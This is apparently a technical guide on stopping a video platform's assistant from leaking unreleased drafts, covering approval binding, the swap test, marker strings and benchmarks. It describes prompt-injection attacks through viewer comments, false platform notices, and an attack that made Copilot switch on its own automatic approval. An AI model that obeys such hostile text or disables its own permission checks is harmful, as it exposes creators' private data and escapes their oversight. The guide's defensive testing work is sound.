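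The approval should cover only what the person saw. *Agent libOS* (2026) makes each permission valid for a single use and ties it to the recipient, the exact content and the versions of the sources. If the assistant changes a word after the creator approves, it has to ask again. Such a system guarantees that only the approved text goes out, but it can't correct a bad decision to approve it.

Suggested replies are also open to misuse because commenters can edit their comments. Suppose a viewer asks whether the series will continue, and the creator approves "Yes, exactly!" as a reply. If the viewer edits the question before the reply is published, the platform can block the reply by tying the approval to the version of the comment that the creator saw. If the viewer changes the question to "Is Episode 7 called The Quarry?" after the reply is published, the reply appears to confirm a title that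 the model never received. A platform could mark replies when the comment above them has changed, or show the version that the creator answered.

The assistant must also be unable to change its own approval settings. Willison's 2025 survey includes an attack that led the coding assistant GitHub Copilot to edit a settings file and turn on automatic approval, which let it run commands without asking anyone.

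### Meta's rule and OpenAI's controls

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the three conditions for an attack into a design rule. In one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties:

- [A] It processes untrustworthy input.
- [B] It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties must have supervision, such as human approval. The third property covers more than ways for data to leave, because it also includes changes that leak nothing, such as deleting a video.

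An assistant that compares comments with a draft would be an [AB] agent, so it could not be allowed to communicate externally. Meta also allows an agent to switch during a session. It can start as [AC], reading public pages with no private data, and then permanently disable external communication before it opens anything private. A creator's assistant could use this method to research a topic on the web before reading the draft. The reverse order would be unsafe because the draft would already be in the assistant's context when it contacted outside websites.

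The rule is weakest where developers must decide what counts as external communication. A developer who thinks only of tools might class Ask Studio's comment summaries as [AB] and overlook the link in the answer. Meta's travel assistant example is more careful, because the assistant may not visit web addresses it constructs itself. Meta reports no tests of the rule and acknowledges that a compliant design can still fail if a user blindly confirms a warning.

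OpenAI's ordinary link check narrows one of ChatGPT's three properties but removes none of them. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, an optional setting that began rolling out widely in June 2026, removes many of the ways a model following a hostile instruction could send data out. ChatGPT can browse only saved copies of web pages and may not display images in ordinary answers. The setting also switches off Deep Research and agent mode.

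Connected apps are harder to restrict. OpenAI advises administrators of company accounts to consider who can see the result of an app's action, and not to allow the action if an attacker might see that result. This applies the confidentiality rule, but it relies on the administrator's judgement. OpenAI also warns that data could still leak through an app or an unforeseen combination of features.

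A sensible default for a video platform would be to turn on a version of Lockdown Mode whenever a draft enters the conversation. OpenAI considers its own setting unnecessary for most users because it disables useful features, but a creator discussing a draft rarely needs live web pages or outside images. If the creator does need them, the assistant can look them up in a separate context.

The protection has to cover every version of the product. Embrace The Red reports that OpenAI left an earlier link check out of its Mac and iPhone apps. A check only in the web version of Ask Studio would likewise leave the mobile app exposed.

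### When the creator acts on a false message

Controlling how data can leave doesn't prevent false answers. OpenAI acknowledges that hostile instructions can still reach the model in Lockdown Mode and distort its answer. In Ask Studio, removing the link would have kept the title from reaching the stranger's server, but the false notice from "YouTube" would have stayed on the creator's screen.

A comment can do harm without containing an instruction. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) describes *judgment manipulation*, in which false content misleads an agent that has to read it to do its job. For example, fifty accounts could falsely claim that a sponsor's product is dangerous. An accurate summary would report the complaint as a major theme, which might lead the creator to cut the sponsored segment.

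A false message can also trick the creator into leaking private data, even if it contains only plain text. If a notice asks the creator to email the unreleased video to a "review team", the creator may do so from an email account that the platform doesn't control. To make such messages less convincing, the platform can display official notices only in a part of Studio that the model can't write to, and tell creators that genuine notices never appear in the chat.

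## Testing whether the separation holds

A later release can undo any of these protections without anyone noticing. A new search index or a shared cache could make drafts accessible to viewers again while the assistant's answers look the same. Whoever signs off on the feature therefore needs tests, run before every release, that inspect what each model receives and what leaves the system.

### The swap test

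The strongest check on a viewer-facing assistant is to change only the private data and keep the viewer's request the same. Engineers set up two copies of a test channel with the same public videos, descriptions and comments. In one copy, the private production note has the title "The Quarry" and the date 8 January for Episode 7. In the other, the note has a different title and date. The engineers ask both copies the same question from the same viewer account and save the context that the code assembles for the model each time. They then compare the two saved files byte for byte, and the test fails if there is any difference.

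The test follows from noninterference. Let *A*(*q*, *r*, *s*) be the context that the code assembles from the viewer's question *q*, the records *r* that the viewer may read, and the private data *s*. For two versions of the private data, the test checks that

*A*(*q*, *r*, *s*₁) = *A*(*q*, *r*, *s*₂).

If the contexts are equal, the answer reveals nothing about which version is real, provided that the model's weights contain nothing from the drafts.

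Comparing answers is much less sensitive than comparing contexts, because a model words its answers differently each time. Suppose the presence of a draft makes the assistant refuse 11% of questions instead of 10%. By the standard formula, engineers would need about 15,000 answers with the draft and 15,000 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing a single pair of contexts can reveal the cause without calling the model, so a program can check many thousands of pairs overnight.

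If the engineers swapped only a title, they would miss a leak that depends on how many drafts exist, so they should also delete every draft, or add fifty on the subject of the question. Deleting the private note in the earlier example would expose the leak caused by late filtering, even though neither copy's context contains a private word. A shared index can fail the test even with a perfect filter, because private passages may change the route an approximate search takes, and therefore which public passages it finds.

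Some differences are harmless, such as the time, a request number or the random delimiters around untrusted text. Engineers should hold the clock and the random seed constant rather than have the comparison ignore those fields, because an ignored field could carry a secret.

Requests that involve several model calls need one more step, because random variation in an early answer changes the context of later calls. Garby and colleagues handle this in their proofs by treating the model as an *oracle*, a source of answers fixed in advance, which makes the rest of the program deterministic. Engineers can fix the answers in a test by recording the model's replies in one run and replaying them in the other. They should also compare errors, retries and the number of model calls, which can also depend on a secret.

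When a creator-facing assistant uses one model to read comments and another to work on the draft, the test runs in both directions. Swapping the draft must not change the comment model's context, and swapping the comments may change only the topic names that the draft model receives. If the comments and the draft share a context, the test can't pass, and the evidence has to come from checking the places where data can leave the assistant.

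A test that has never failed may be broken, so before relying on a pass, engineers should deliberately connect the private index and confirm that the comparison shows a difference.

### Marker strings

The swap test covers only the contexts it captures, but drafts also pass through transcription, error reports and caches. To find leaks there, engineers can plant *marker strings*, which are long, random and exist nowhere else. They put a different marker in each draft's title, script, subtitles and rejected titles, and add one that someone reads aloud in the footage and another that appears on screen. Programs then search for the markers in public answers, suggested replies, link addresses, logs and indexes. Because each marker is planted in only one place, finding it also identifies which part of which draft leaked.

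In their trial with real Gmail and Notion accounts, Shim and colleagues similarly put invented sensitive facts in the inbox and counted a leak whenever one appeared word for word on a Notion page the assistant had written.

Markers need to be long because short strings can match unrelated text. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) makes this criticism of a training method that searched a model's output for forbidden strings, 10.3% of which had four characters or fewer. A string search also misses paraphrases, as can a guard that matches only wording.

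Paraphrase may be a minor problem when nobody is trying to hide the leak. In *Capable but Careless* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, a fixed matching program and a model used as a judge gave the same verdict on 97.7% of possible leaks. But if an attacker asks for a title backwards or in translation, a search for the original string will find nothing.

Each test draft should therefore also contain an invented fact, such as an unusual colour for the unannounced phone. A person or a judging model then looks for that fact in any wording. Judging models miss some leaks. In *CI-Work* (2026), a benchmark for office agents, the judge agreed with the majority of three human readers in 88.0% of cases, and 38 of the 43 disagreements were leaks that the readers saw and the judge missed. *AgentLeak* (2026) gives a miss rate of 7.4% for its own judge and treats its measured leak rates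 as lower bounds. It also inspects seven channels, some of them internal to the system, because private data can leak through another channel even when the answer appears to contain none.

An index of embeddings stores text as lists of numbers, so a text search can't find a marker in it. Engineers can instead compare the record IDs in the public index with a list of the private records, and query the index with sentences from the private drafts to see what it returns.

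### Changes of visibility and team roles

A video can be a draft, private, scheduled, unlisted, members-only or public. There are 30 possible changes between these six states, few enough to test every one the platform permits. For each change, testers ask about the video from test accounts just before it, immediately after it, and again once caches and indexes have had time to update.

When an owner makes a video private, the assistant's next answer must not use it. When an owner publishes a video, the assistant should be able to use the marker in the final cut but not the markers in earlier cuts or rejected titles. Tests should also check that public material becomes available, because an assistant that answered nothing would pass every test for leaks. Scheduled videos need tests one minute before and one minute after the release time, with the test account in a different time zone. A premiere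 needs a test halfway through, when only the first half is public.

The tests for team roles need a table of expected results, with an entry for each combination of role and kind of data. The earlier list of labels has ten kinds of data, and a channel has an owner and at least four team roles, so the table needs at least 50 entries. Before the tests run, someone other than the developer should decide what each role may see. The swap test also works for roles. If engineers change only the channel's revenue, the context for a limited editor must stay the same.

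Testers should also send requests directly to the internal services, because the researcher who had the subtitle editor role obtained a channel's viewing figures by modifying a request. Testers can easily forget to check conversations that several team members share, and cases where the owner removes someone from the team halfway through a conversation.

### Hostile comments

Testing a creator-facing assistant against a fixed list of known attacks can find mistakes in a new release, but passing is weak evidence of security. NIST, the US standards agency, found that an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted earlier attacks much better than its predecessor. When NIST's testers developed new attacks for the upgraded model, these succeeded far more often than the earlier ones.

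The same gap appears with newer models. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested DeepSeek-v4-Pro behind the classifier PIGuard. None of the fixed attacks succeeded, but 8.2% of the adaptive ones did. PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 89.5% to 54.4%, so reviewers should consider lost features as well as blocked attacks before signing off.

In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) tested their own defence, in which a model rewrites each tool result to remove instructions. None of the original attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark's Slack tests got past it. The attack success rate reached 30% after the team added attacks disguised as harmless metadata and others from a model that knew the defence and learned from its failures.

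Testers should have the design documents, the classifier's scores and a test channel where they can see every answer. This level of access is realistic because a real attacker can practise on their own channel. The testers should include people and automated attackers. NIST recommends contests in which people attack real models and defences.

The test should also vary the creator's requests. In *AutoDojo*'s banking tests with an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action open and 13.9% when the user specified the request fully. A creator who types "deal with my comments" may therefore be at greater risk than one who asks for a summary.

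Testers should also try each attack several times. The US AI Safety Institute found that repeating attacks raised their average success rate from 57% to 80%, according to the AI tools company Weights & Biases. Test conversations should run for several turns, because *Loose Lips* (2026), which studied dialogues between two agents, found that leaks from reasoning models rose up to threefold between one turn and six.

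To decide whether an attack succeeded, testers need a record of every link, image request and tool call. The assistant's answer alone isn't enough, because hostile text can tell the assistant not to mention it, as the email in EchoLeak did. Testers should record separately whether the model followed the hostile comment and whether private data left the system. If the model put a private title into a link and the code removed the link, the exit control worked, but the model still followed the comment and needs attention.

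Some test requests should involve no attacker. In an example from *PrivacyAlign*, GPT-5.5 wrote a grant application for a charity and included the charity's bank balance, which the funder didn't need. Similarly, a creator's assistant could include the channel's revenue in an email to a sponsor.

### What 300 clean trials establish

Suppose testers run 300 independent trials and see no leak. If each trial had probability *p* of leaking, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − *p*)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

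*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

The true leak rate could be zero, but the trials can't rule out a rate as high as about 1%, which would mean 10,000 leaks in a million uses. For larger numbers of trials without a leak, the upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

| Trials without a leak | 95% upper bound on the leak rate | Leaks still possible in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
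| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Even these bounds are too low if the trials resemble one another. Asking 30 questions ten times each gives 300 trials, but if leaks depend mainly on the question, they count as closer to 30 independent trials, with a bound of about 10%. Both successful attacks in Garby and colleagues' 1,296 runs were on the same task, so repeating the other tasks would never have found them. The bounds also assume that the testers notice every leak. If their judge misses half, the 1% bound for 300 independent trials doubles to 2%.

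The calculation says nothing about an attacker who adapts, because it covers only the mix of inputs that the testers used.

A structural check doesn't have this limit. If the viewer-facing assistant's account has no permission to read the private index, an engineer can confirm this by checking the database's list of permissions and attempting a read, which the database should refuse. The result holds for every question a viewer could type, including those no tester thought of. It still depends on the database enforcing its permissions, the public index containing no drafts, and there being no other route to private data. Engineers can check each of these directly.

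Garby and colleagues' theorem goes further, covering every program in their language, including code that a model writes while the program runs.

Engineers can test exits by replacing the model with a short script that tries to put a marker into every link, image, reply and tool call. If the code blocks every attempt to send the marker to someone who isn't allowed to read it, the protection doesn't depend on how well a model resists hostile comments. Zhou and colleagues similarly made their models carry out every attack. The script can test only the exits on its list, so someone should look for missing ones whenever the platform adds a feature.

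The swap test gives an exact result for each pair of channels it compares, but it can't cover every possible draft. A code review can cover the rest by showing that the code that assembles a viewer's context has no access to private data.

### What public benchmarks measure and miss

The public benchmarks AgentDojo, PrivacyLens and ConVerse don't test whether private data stays out of a public assistant's context, though a supplier might offer them as evidence.

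| Benchmark | Size | What happens in a test | How it detects failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 97 tasks; 629 security cases at launch, 949 in a later version | Outside material contains hostile instructions while an agent does office, banking, travel or Slack tasks | Fixed code inspects the simulated accounts afterwards |
| PrivacyLens | 493 cases | An agent with private information writes a message for its user; nobody attacks it | A small language model looks for sensitive details |
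| ConVerse | 864 attacks, of which 611 target private data | An outside agent questions a user's assistant over several turns | GPT-5 compares the conversation with a list of private details |

AgentDojo is the closest benchmark for testing hostile comments. It places attacks where an outsider's text would naturally appear, such as the body of an email, then uses code to check whether, for instance, money moved. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) points out that checking with code avoids relying on a model's judgement. But the benchmark doesn't test changes to visibility or team roles. The original paper, *AgentDojo* (2024), notes that it also has no images and doesn't limit the length or format of an attack, as a comment box would.

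Bhagwatkar and colleagues found faults in AgentDojo's scoring. Some attacks overwrite information that the agent needs, such as the amount on a bill, so the agent fails the task even if it ignores the attack. One check requires exactly one new message in a user's inbox, so the agent fails if it sends the right message and another one. Correcting such faults raised the share of tasks that an undefended GPT-4o completed under attack from 60.87% to 72.19%, so the original scoring had exaggerated how much attacks disrupt useful work.

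*PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests models for accidental disclosure by first asking them whether sharing a piece of information would be acceptable, then having them write the message. GPT-4 answered 98% of the questions correctly but leaked information in 26% of its messages. A platform therefore can't test its assistant by asking whether it would reveal a draft.

The benchmark is narrow because the model under test wrote only the last message, after GPT-4 had carried out all the earlier steps in every case. The scoring is also doubtful. Shao and colleagues measured their judge's accuracy at 92%, but in *BodhiPromptShield* (2026) two independent readers each agreed with the judge on only about 75% of 120 decisions.

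*PrivacyAlign* found that PrivacyLens's list of sensitive details often includes information the recipient asked for. In one case, a user sends a fertility clinic the details it needs for a consultation, and the benchmark counts her available dates as a leak. GPT-5.5's leak rate of 39.8% on PrivacyLens is hard to interpret because a model can improve its score by refusing to help.

*ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) tests a situation like that of a persistent viewer questioning an assistant. It gave assistants the private files of 12 invented users and had an outside agent request details under plausible pretexts, such as asking about family visits to recommend a guest room. GPT-5 leaked private details in 84.68% of the privacy attacks and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 37.91%, although GPT-5 also completed more of the users' plans.

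ConVerse is difficult partly because 36.3% of its privacy attacks seek information that the assistant should share in a vaguer form. A viewer-facing assistant that never receives drafts doesn't have to decide how much of them to reveal, so ConVerse is more relevant to a creator's assistant that negotiates with a sponsor. It uses a model to simulate the user's files and tools, and its attacks don't adapt to a particular defence. GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the models tested.

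All three benchmarks give the assistant private data and score what it does with that data. They can help a platform choose a model for its creator-facing assistant, but a good score can't replace the swap test.

### Records that can settle a suspected leak

The *Operation Octo* claim remained unsettled partly because no record of what the search had read was public. A platform can keep fuller records than those eWeek recommended. For each model call, it should save:

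- the time, the software version, the role of the person asking and the audience for the answer;
- the number and version of every record in the context, with its label at that moment;
- a fingerprint of the whole context;
- every exit that the model tried to use, with the destination and the code's decision;
- the answer.

Suppose a viewer posts a screenshot in which the assistant names "The Quarry". Investigators can compare it with the saved answer to see whether it is genuine. If the log lists the private production note among the records in the context, the separation failed, and investigators can check the saved label to see whether the note was mislabeled or the code ignored a correct label. If the log lists only public records, they can read those records to see whether one contained the title. If none did, the model may have guessed the title or learned it in training, among other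 possibilities.

Saving every context in full would create a second copy of every draft, probably with weaker protection than the first. Logging record numbers is usually enough, because an authorised investigator can look up the text. The fingerprint should be a *keyed hash*, a short code that software computes from the text and a secret key. With an ordinary hash, anyone who obtained the log could test a million likely titles and see which one matched. The address of a blocked link may also contain a private title, so the log can keep the website's name and a keyed hash of the rest.

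If the log holds only record numbers and the creator deletes a draft, the platform can tell that the draft was in a context but not what it contained. A platform that needs the full text for investigations could encrypt it with a separate key for each channel and destroy the key after, say, 30 days.

Every log entry should inherit the label of the context it describes, and no assistant should be able to search the logs. Viewers' questions also need protection, because people type personal things into chat boxes.

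The same tests can continue after launch. The platform can keep a few channels with markers in their drafts and raise an alarm if a marker appears in a public answer. For a small sample of real questions, it can build the viewer's context a second time from the same public records, with the private store disconnected, and compare the fingerprints of the two versions.

### Acceptance checklist

The evidence should come from the exact software and settings that the platform will release. An item without evidence counts as a failure.

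| Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Private data doesn't affect a viewer's context | Swap-test report with the swaps used, the number of pairs and one deliberate failure |
| The viewer-facing assistant can't read private stores | The account's permissions and a log of refused reads |
| Markers stay out of public outputs, logs and public indexes | Search report listing where engineers planted markers and where they looked |
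| Changes of visibility apply from the next request | Timed results for every permitted change |
| Each team role gets only its own data | Completed table of roles and data, including direct requests to internal services |
| Exits stay closed even if the model obeys an attacker | Results of the scripted leak attempts in the web and mobile apps |
| Informed attackers have tested the creator-facing assistant | Report from people and automated attackers with attempts, successes and fixes |
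| Models and caches that viewers share contain no drafts | List of training data and the cache settings |
| Staff can investigate a leak without a second store of drafts | Record of a staged leak that they traced from the logs, and a search of those logs for draft text |
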